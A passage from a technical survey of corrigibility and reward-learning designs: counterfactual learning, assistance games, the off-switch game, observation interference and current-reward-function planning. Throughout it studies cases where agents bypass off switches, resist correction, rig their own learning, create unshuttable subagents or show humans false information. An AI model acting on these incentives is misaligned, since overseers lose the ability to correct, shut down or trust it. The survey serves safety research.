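The *policy counterfactual* method applies the default-policy construction to this example. The bar reward now depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which amounts to whether they are an adult. Checking every ID would be a bad way to run the venue, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, but the robot only has to predict the results of that policy, not follow it. An extra wristband no longer makes a sale more valuable. However, the staff also lose control over the robot, because the actual wristband matters only as evidence of age. If they took a wristband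 from an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would still be rewarded for serving that person.

*Causal counterfactual.* To give the staff back that control, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the bar reward count only for customers whom a human has checked. The robot can't affect who is checked, and it usually can't tell who was, because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. It therefore treats each customer at the bar as one who might have been checked. Checked customers always have the right wristband status, so the robot serves people with wristbands and refuses the rest. It gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, since a human would have removed them from any customer who counts toward the reward. The protection fails if the robot can see that a customer went unchecked, because serving or refusing that customer then has no effect on its reward.

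*Effective disbelief.* Here the agent acts as if some event $Z$ could never happen. The designers pay it a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens and its normal reward $R$ otherwise. If the agent can't influence the probability of $Z$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$P(Z)\,c + P(\text{not } Z)\, V_{\text{not }Z}(\pi),$$

and the policy affects only the last factor. The agent therefore chooses as it would if it were certain that $Z$ was impossible. If $Z$ is "no human checks this customer", the robot behaves as if every customer will be checked. But it makes no preparations for $Z$, and if it ever discovers that $Z$ has happened, every action is worth $c$ and it has no reason to behave well.

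*Compensatory rewards.* These are for an agent that will switch from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$. Armstrong and O'Rourke call them corrective rewards. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off payment of

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

the most it could have expected under the old reward function minus what it now expects under the new one. Before the switch, the gains it expects from $R'$ cancel out, so it acts as if it would go on maximising $R$. Afterwards the payment is in the past, and it simply maximises $R'$.

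Suppose the robot has one reward function for the door and another for the bar. A wristband is worth 1 at the bar, but an adjustment to the robot's reward subtracts that 1, so only the penalties at the door affect its choice. These average 1/300 per customer if it gives wristbands to people who look adult and 1/200 if it gives them to everyone. It therefore chooses the first policy and later serves anyone with a wristband.

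The rules of the example give these expected rewards per customer, assuming the robot then does its best at the bar.

| Reward scheme | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.497 | **0.990** |
| Policy counterfactual | **0.1667** | 0.1633 |
| Causal counterfactual, or effective disbelief with $c = 0$ | **0.0017** | 0 |
| Compensatory reward | **−0.0033** | −0.0050 |

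All the methods lead to the right choice, but by a margin of at most 0.0033. They remove the robot's reason to hand out too many wristbands but give it little reason to be careful, so the rest of that reason has to come from the rare penalties at the door. A small unrelated benefit from handing out wristbands would reverse the choice.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Compensatory rewards are the most appealing of these methods for an agent that people may want to correct or switch off, because they allow the agent's goal to really change during the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the compensation isn't stable, since the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of $R'$, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the compensation.

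The size of the compensating reward also depends on what it compensates for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies shutdown in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine helps a person whose goals it has to learn. In one naive version, a machine that shuts down receives the reward it would expect once it had reached the state where someone can press the button. This makes it indifferent to the button only once it reaches that state. If another route is worth more, it can still gain by avoiding that state or by turning itself into a machine without a button. The paper suggests giving it the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

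Even with the right compensating reward, an indifferent agent plans as if the change will never come. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of an agent that will need some of its actuators (the parts it uses to act on the world) only after someone presses a button. Before then, it won't give up even a little reward to keep them working. The proposed fix is an extra reward for keeping them usable. The amount doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, so the agent has no new reason to encourage or prevent a press.

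*Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but one condition of the proof is that the agent can still obey them no matter how it behaved earlier. An agent that doesn't prepare for an instruction may break this condition by creating subagents (programs that work on its behalf) that nobody can shut down, and indifference to the button gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

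### Whose word the default makes final

Counterfactual learning doesn't need compensation, because the agent's goal never depends on its behaviour. The goal does depend heavily on which default the designers choose. In the gridworld, the default of moving east makes the mother the authority, but the agent would learn just as accurately from the father if the default were to move west. If the child's default is to toss a coin to choose which parent to ask, neither parent's answer alone settles the reward. When the parents' answers are independent, hearing "banker" from one raises the probability of $R_B$ only to ¾, because the other might have said "doctor".

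Doing nothing looks like the most neutral default, and it works well in the envelope example because someone will write the message anyway. It would be useless in the gridworld. Under the original process, an agent that asks nobody ends up evenly split, so with this default the agent would be evenly split in every environment, whatever it heard. It would always go straight for the money, even when both parents would say doctor. It would behave like the riggable agent that avoided asking, except that no answer could change its mind.

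Designers could instead choose a default policy that tries only to learn as much as possible. Such a policy might be dangerous to run, for example because it pressed people hard for answers, but the agent would only have to imagine running it. However, the agent would then adopt the goals that people would have stated under that pressure. A good default has to bring out the relevant opinions without distorting them, and the mathematics doesn't show how to find one.

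### Answering the counterfactual question

The agent also needs to estimate what feedback it would have received under the default policy. According to Everitt and Hutter, it can learn to do this if the causal mechanisms behind the feedback are learnable and stable, meaning that they work the same way in the actual world and under the default. A user who always resets two parameters to the same values easily meets this condition. It is harder to estimate what a person would want after a year without an assistant that has in fact advised them every day.

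Two models of the environment can predict the same observations but give the agent different goals. Suppose the child's default is to ask its mother, who tosses a coin to decide when she is asked. We could model this as two equally likely environments, one in which the coin is bound to land on "banker" and one in which it is bound to land on "doctor". If the child hears "banker", it learns which environment it is in and becomes a banker. Or we could model it as a single environment in which she gives each answer half the time, so the child has nothing to learn about its environment. The formula then gives each career a probability of one half, and the child stays evenly split even after its mother has answered.

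Using only deterministic environments avoids this problem, since what the mother says then always reveals something about the environment. But to learn anything about its mother's answer from its father's, the child still needs to know how the two are related, and it can't learn that by asking only one parent.

The agent's incentive to learn what would have been said can also cause problems. Everitt and Hutter show that, under assumptions about how the stored reward function affects the world, a counterfactual agent's only instrumental reason to influence that function is to make it more informative about what it would have been under the default policy. They note that an incentive to gather information might still lead an agent to forcibly interrogate its user, which wouldn't change the agent's goal but could help the agent discover it sooner.

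### Corrections that would never have been made

A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default. Suppose that in rocks and diamonds, the user sees the first diamond arrive, realises it is glass, and changes the parameters so that diamonds score −1. Under the default, the agent would have stayed beside the user and no diamond would have arrived. The user would have gone on wanting diamonds, so an agent that understands this keeps bringing glass.

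Here the protection against manipulation is working as designed. The agent disregards the user's new opinion because its own actions helped to cause it, and the formula doesn't distinguish between causing an opinion by deception and causing it by revealing a fact. The 2018 report by Everitt and Hutter raises a similar concern about questions. The agent can't usefully ask for a particular piece of information if the default policy would never have led to it, and has to rely on a default that "wanders into a situation" where the user would provide it.

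A default policy that ran longer or gathered more information would help. For example, the designers could have the imagined agent bring one diamond and wait for the user's reaction. But they would have to foresee which reactions will matter, and agents learn reward functions from people partly because designers can't foresee everything.

### Changing the process while it runs

Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that designers can modify during the run to be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who make the modifications. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore can't rely on correcting such mistakes as they appear, and have to get a great deal right in advance. They have to choose the default and the prior, and define the terms that the process uses. If the child is to learn by "asking a parent", something has to determine what counts as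 asking and who counts as a parent. In the gridworld, the agent asks a parent by entering a square, but a real agent might count a recording of the mother as a parent, or count a question worded so that she could answer only one way as asking. Even if the default is just a list of movements, the process still has to recognise an answer in the history those movements would produce.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a design in which a permanent "container" reward function calculates each reward using a "payload" reward function, which authorised people can replace through an input terminal. The agent can then have a reason to protect the container but not the payload. By default, though, the terminal gives the agent a new incentive to manipulate the people who use it, so dividing the reward function doesn't remove the dilemma.

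Everitt and Hutter propose a different combination, in which the agent learns counterfactually but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process, and so doesn't try to prevent such a change. If the agent starts ignoring legitimate corrections, its users can replace the process with one that outputs the reward function currently in memory. This would let the user with the glass diamonds regain control, if the user notices the problem and can still reach the system. But the agent also has no reason to protect its learning process from accidents or from other people.

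## Inferring a fixed objective directly

The counterfactual agent disregarded the user's rejection of the glass diamond. A different kind of agent treats the rejection as evidence of what the user wanted from the start. It assumes that the intended reward function is a fixed but hidden fact about the world. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because its actions affect only what it finds out about that function.

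The main design of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It is a game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both players know the initial probability of each value. Both receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming these as goals. Researchers now often call such games *assistance games*.

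### What a forced answer is worth

Suppose the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the user responds with data $D$, such as an answer or a correction. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid D, s, a) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta, s, a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta', s, a)\,P(\theta')}.$$

The factor $P(D \mid \theta, s, a)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that the user would respond this way if $\theta$ described what they want. It depends on the robot's action, so the robot can account for how that action influences the response.

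Suppose a robot has time to bring either three rocks or one diamond. Each object is worth 1 if it is the kind the user wants and 0 otherwise, and at the start both kinds are equally likely. If the robot asks a plain question, the user names the right kind 90% of the time. The robot can also ask a leading question, to which the user always answers "rocks".

If the user answers "rocks" to the plain question, the probability that they want rocks rises to

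$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

After the leading question it is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5,$$

the same as before the robot asked.

| Robot's question | Probability of rocks afterwards | What it brings | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Rocks | 1.5 |
| Plain | 0.9 or 0.1 | Whichever kind the user names | **1.8** |
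| Leading | 0.5 | Rocks | 1.5 |

A robot that adopted the user's answer as its goal would value the leading question at 3, because it would be sure to end up wanting rocks. The Bayesian robot gains nothing from the leading question, or from bribes, threats or answers it types in itself, because if the answer would have been the same whatever the user wanted, the likelihoods are equal and cancel out.

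### Reasons to influence the data

Everitt and Hutter call this approach direct learning. They claim that, under three assumptions, a direct learner's only instrumental reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. The reward depends on the state and the intended reward function. The agent can't change that function, so the data can help the agent only by informing its later choices.

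Their first assumption is that the data affect the world only through the agent. This fails if, for example, the company that rents out the robot publishes its users' ratings, and well-rated robots get better tools. The robot then has a reason to coax a good rating out of its user, even if it learns nothing from the rating.

The data must also reveal nothing useful about how the world works, apart from the intended reward function. Otherwise, a robot that doesn't know which parts of the floor will give way could set off in different directions just to provoke corrections, and learn from the user's shouts which parts are unsafe.

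Finally, the reward must not depend on the data themselves. If the intended reward function includes a point for every compliment the user gives, the robot gains by extracting compliments, even if it can tell they are insincere.

Everitt and Hutter expect that such assumptions will often hold only partly, and recommend judging case by case how much this matters. Even when all three hold, the remaining incentive can be harmful. In the example above, a method of questioning that made the user's answers completely reliable would raise the expected reward from 1.8 to 2. The robot would use it whenever doing so reduced the reward by less than 0.2. Because the robot gains from pressure that produces true answers, though not from pressure that produces a fixed answer, forcible interrogation is as much a risk here as with counterfactual agents. The robot will refrain only if the reward functions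 it considers possible penalize the user's distress heavily enough.

### A likelihood the agent cannot learn

The robot in the example knew that plain answers are right 90% of the time. It could not have learned this from experience. It can observe how often users say "rocks" after each question, but it never observes $\theta$ or the rewards that depend on it, so it has nothing to check the answers against. The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood, as Everitt and Hutter point out.

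When the data are human actions, a common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes the human picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to them and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose high-value actions. Everitt and Hutter object that this doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, which needn't look like anyone's attempt to get what they want.

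The effect of such a mistake depends on how the agent predicts answers. Suppose the designer's likelihood treats the leading question as 90% reliable too. If the robot also predicts answers with this likelihood, it expects "rocks" only half the time and has no reason to prefer the leading question, though it can still be misled by the answer. If it instead predicts answers with a separate model trained on experience, it expects the leading question to always produce "rocks" and leave it 90% confident in rocks. It values the question at $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and asks it. The process is riggable again, although the designer set it up as inference about a fixed fact.

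The right likelihood also depends on how people expect the robot to interpret their actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a faster way to solve CIRL games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human teaches, and the robot gets more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on the same idea. A person who slowly carries one diamond across the room may be demonstrating what they like. A robot that interprets this as an attempt to collect as much as possible will draw the wrong conclusion.

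Computation is becoming less of an obstacle than specifying the likelihood a robot uses to choose between possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and reports that it helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

### Overruling a valid order

An agent that infers what people want will sometimes decide that an order is mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot should obey. In their model, a human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's reward is the sum of its features weighted by $\theta$, which the human knows.

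"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that infers $\theta$ from all the orders so far does better than one that always obeys. Some disobedience is clearly desirable. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

This result depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose there are two features, and three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of them. Any weights that make the middle action better than one of its neighbours make it worse than the other, so the robot never has a reason to prefer it. If the human orders the middle action because it is the quietest, but the designers left noise out of the robot's list of features, the robot will overrule a good order, however often the human repeats it.

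Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models are missing features obey less than they should, and can do worse than robots that always obey. Extra, irrelevant features make a robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a model that is too complex. They also suggest that the robot ignore its prior and use the $\theta$ that makes the human's past orders most probable. Such a robot follows the first order whenever any other robot that infers $\theta$ would, and its choices don't depend on its estimate of how rational the human is. Because it should nearly always obey the first order, early disobedience is a sign that its model is missing features, and the robot can then defer to the human.

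### Leaving the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, and being off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is worth 4, so waiting is worth 2 on average. The robot does not disable its off switch because it expects the human to use the switch only when that serves their shared goal.

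The incentive weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $2 - 3\varepsilon$, and the robot does better to act alone once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one third. It also weakens as the robot learns. A robot that already knows the action is worth 4 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for an imperfect one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too sure has little reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too unsure defers so much that it isn't useful. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

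Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when a robot's code contains an error. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50 because $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is more than 1 for both values of $\theta$. The faulty robot therefore takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about $\theta$. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the right order, the average is −1.05.

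A shutdown button alone doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot does anything else. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the state where the button works.

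The earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ are correct given its evidence. Carey also criticised a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as a single action. It will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down again. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that people can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

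In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed the game instead of adding an error. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off, the robot concludes that the proposal was bad but stays on, because its next idea might be better. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" solves this. However, people make errors when judging long plans, which gives the robot more reason to ignore them. Asking about every small step would reduce the errors but take up so much of the human's time that the robot sometimes does best by acting without asking.

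Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the human has just rejected. That is fair for their examples, but not for Carey's faulty robot. A commenter on their post argued that the main problem is the robot having a wrong model of people, rather than human irrationality itself, since a robot that knows exactly how people err can allow for it.

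### When the assistant sees what the human cannot

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the favourable assumptions that the human is rational, asking is free, and both players want exactly the same thing. They find that the robot may still bypass the switch.

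In the main example, an assistant has code that should delete files on the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
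| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The human can now also infer from a request for approval that the code is modern.

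Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human's observations cover everything relevant in its own, and that it never needs to defer if its observations cover everything relevant in the human's. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less, even though both look like sensible fixes. For example, in a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

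Communication helps if there is enough of it. An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer, and in the file example this would raise the average to 2. But with a more limited channel, adding one possible message can take the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

None of this harms the human according to the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a concern. They leave open how often their examples arise in practice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states a narrower requirement, that an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests *in specified circumstances*. Under that requirement, running harmless legacy code unasked may be acceptable, provided the designers can say in advance which circumstances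 matter.

Another reply is to build deference into the agent's objective rather than rely on uncertainty to produce it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility functions, for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the partially observed game, and extends the guarantees to several rounds. However, deferring can reduce how well the agent does on the task. In the file example without messages, an assistant that always waits gives up 0.75 of the 1.75 it could have earned.

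### Hiding information to help

An assistant that shares the human's goal can also have reason to restrict what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as taking an action that leaves the human with less information than an otherwise equivalent action. In one example, a human wants to install a version of CUDA, a software package, from a list. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can't send messages, so its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones.

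Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes interference of this kind. Interference is never necessary if the assistant has no private information or can send messages freely. They doubt that free messages would remove the need for it in practice, because reading takes time and people may misunderstand. They also prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. A human learns more from the short list than from the full one, but only if they know the assistant's policy of hiding exactly the incompatible versions.

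Human error gives the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The human could learn which option is better from a short summary, or also learn its value from the full manual. With a Boltzmann-rational human and $\beta = 1$, the average payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, because a human who knows the difference is only 1 often chooses wrongly. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every positive $\beta$.

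They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The human could see one number for each product, and the assistant could see the other for some of them. When the assistant had no private observations, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more it could see, the more it gained by hiding some products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant it made the choice itself.

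In their remaining example, a human is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics processing, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. If the human just picks the better option on the screen, a choice between two ordinary computers won't reveal that preference. So the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine and sees which one the human picks. Everitt and Hutter's claim allows only the incentive to make the data more informative about the intended reward function, and here the assistant acts on that incentive by showing the human something false. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the need for this, since the human can then state the preference outright.

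## Evaluating plans with the current reward function

An agent that infers what people want depends on a likelihood that its designers have to supply. A simpler remedy keeps the implemented reward function and changes which version of it the agent plans with. At time $k$, the agent scores every future it predicts with the parameters $\Theta_k$ that it has at that moment, even if other parameters will be in force later. It replaces the first of these sums with the second:

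$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent's action at time $k$ comes too late to change $\Theta_k$. It can still change $\Theta_{k+1}$ and later parameters, but those no longer appear in the sum, so changing them to give higher rewards doesn't directly raise the score.

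In rocks and diamonds, the standard learner got a reward of 2 per time step by flipping the diamond tile and bringing both objects. The starting parameters give +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, so under them the same plan is worth $1 - 1 = 0$, while bringing only the rock is worth 1.

The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2007), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its current utility function. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that chooses its next program at every step by the value it expects from each. According to Hibbard, they didn't specify what the agent should do when several programs are equally good. His rule that an agent changes only for a strict improvement covers this case.

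Hibbard proves by contradiction that such an agent keeps its policy. If switching to another policy were strictly better, then after some observation the other policy would choose a better action and successor than the agent's own policy. But the agent's policy always chooses the best available action and successor, so switching can't be strictly better.

Hibbard also noted that an agent can't evaluate a better model of the world this way, because it uses the old model to forecast what the new one would achieve. It has to improve its model using its past observations. Similarly, an agent that judges a corrected reward function by the faulty one it replaces will at best find the two equally good.

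The agent no longer gains directly from changing its reward function, but the function can still change, and the agent then pursues a different goal. It might spend the first half of a run pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half pushing them out again to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is called *time-inconsistent*. How the agent treats the next change depends on whether it accounts for such changes of goal when it plans.

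### Foreseeing the change or ignoring it

A *TI-considering* agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. It starts planning with the last decision, working out which action it would take in each possible state under each possible set of parameters. It then moves back one decision at a time, choosing the best action given what it would do later.

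A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep its current reward function for the rest of the run. It predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores them with $\Theta_k$, and takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step, it plans again with the parameters it has then. It doesn't need to predict how its reward function will change, so it is simpler to program.

In the 2021 version of rocks and diamonds, the user's tile lies in the agent's way, and stepping on it corrects the parameters. Suppose the agent will have ten rewarded time steps left if it walks through the user's tile, eight if it walks around that tile, and six if it walks around that tile and also flips the diamond tile. The agents value these routes as follows.

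| | Through the user's tile | Around the user | Around the user and over the diamond tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 10 | 8 | **12** |
| TI-considering agent | −10 | **8** | 0 |
| TI-ignoring agent | **10** | 8 | 6 |
| Result by the intended reward function | 10 | −8 | 0 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that it would bring the diamond after meeting the user, and its current reward parameters give the diamond −1 per time step. It therefore avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to bring the rock whichever route it takes, so it chooses the shortest. The user corrects it on the way, and it brings the diamond.

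This good result depends on where the user is standing, because the TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor looks for the user. If the user stood a few squares to one side, the agent would walk past and bring the rock. If the diamond tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would unintentionally flip the tile too.

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable AI would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and Hutter point out that this argument assumes a TI-considering agent. In their causal diagrams, the motive to preserve goals comes from the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The agent's first action affects its later reward function, which affects its later action and so the later state and reward. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if there were no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, which breaks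 the path.

### Private, uninformative and state-based

These results hold only if the agent has no other reason to care about its reward function. Everitt and Hutter state three assumptions that rule out such reasons.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent might change it to strike a deal with them. The deal increases reward as measured by the agent's current reward function, so evaluating plans with that function doesn't prevent the change.

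It must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If the user's reaction to a change in the reward function reveals something useful, an agent may tamper with the function just to see the reaction. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two doors leads to the rocks, and the user always runs to the correct one when the reward parameters look wrong. The agent can then find the rocks by making the parameters look wrong and watching where the user goes.

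Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the world and not the reward parameters in force at the time. Designers who want an agent to welcome correction might deliberately break this assumption by adding a point for every time step on which the parameters differ from the original ones. The agent would then gain by altering the parameters, even when it evaluates plans with its current reward function.

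TI-considering agents need all three assumptions. Everitt and Hutter claim that if these hold, such an agent's only instrumental reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it here means keeping the agent's later behaviour optimal under its current reward function, so the agent may still accept a change to the function that leaves that behaviour equally good.

Privacy and state-based rewards are enough to ensure that TI-ignoring agents have no instrumental reason to influence the reward function at all. These agents don't need the second assumption because they plan as if they would never see their later reward functions, so they can't plan to learn anything from them.

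### Harmless self-modification and resistance to correction

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that meets this criterion is TI-considering. It won't set its utility function to a constant 1, but the same reasoning makes it resist its designers when they try to fix a mistake in that function.

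Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this and listed two related problems. An agent that learns its values by gradually changing its utility function will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

The first problem already appeared in the cake-and-death example, where a TI-considering agent scored the future by its present, evenly split values and never asked which values were right. A TI-ignoring agent expects the same value whether or not it asks, because it plans to cause three deaths whatever the answer is. It is indifferent to being told the answer, so it won't spend any effort on finding out. Current-reward-function evaluation therefore brings back a problem that scoring the future by later values had solved.

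The 2016 paper treated an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification as defective, since it might damage itself by accident. By 2021, Everitt and Hutter considered the same way of planning useful. In the 2016 model, only the agent could change its utility function, so ignoring changes had no advantage. When a user can also correct the reward function, an agent that protects it from accidents also resists the user's corrections. Which kind of agent is better depends on whether preventing accidents matters more than allowing corrections.

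### Interruptions and learning algorithms

The choice of learning algorithm may determine which variant a trained system resembles. Most of the evidence comes from a related problem, in which a person overrides an agent's actions but doesn't change its reward function. *New paper: Safely interruptible agents* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an operator who presses a red button to stop an agent from carrying out a harmful sequence of actions. If the agent expects reward from that sequence, it may learn to disable the button. The paper, by Orseau and Armstrong, proves that some algorithms don't learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and shows how to adapt others.

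Q-learning and Sarsa, another standard algorithm, illustrate the difference. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, each moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Sarsa's target, $a'$ is the next action that the agent actually takes. If an operator overrides that action, Sarsa learns from the override. Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not anyone lets the agent take it.

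Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but half the time an operator turns the robot back and it gets 0. A detour is worth 7, and there is no discounting. Q-learning values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it. Sarsa values it at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ and takes the detour. Sarsa behaves like Q-learning here if it updates with the action the robot would have taken without the operator.

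Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one policy while following another. Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that designers can't use this distinction to determine which algorithms ignore interruptions. One on-policy generalisation of Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't, and neither do evolution strategies, an on-policy method that tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well. Designers therefore have to examine each algorithm's update rule.

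From this work, Everitt and Hutter infer only that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. An algorithm can ignore overridden actions without ignoring changes to the reward function. The gridworld agent used Q-learning, yet it learned to ask its mother a pointless question because it collected its reward under whichever reward function it had acquired. A designer who wants a TI-ignoring agent also has to make sure it learns from scores given by its current reward function.

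### Fixing the learning process instead

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't plan to learn, while the agents that infer or reconstruct a reward function do. Everitt and Hutter's combined design, mentioned earlier for counterfactual learners, plans to learn but ignores changes to the learning process itself. It suits direct inference too. Let $L_k$ be the learning process in the agent's memory at time $k$, which turns a series of data $D_1, \dots, D_m$ into a reward function. The agent scores each predicted future with the reward function that $L_k$ would learn from the data in that future:

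$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R\big(S_t;\, L_k(D_1,\dots,D_m)\big).$$

The reward function can change as evidence arrives, but the rule for interpreting the evidence stays the same throughout the calculation.

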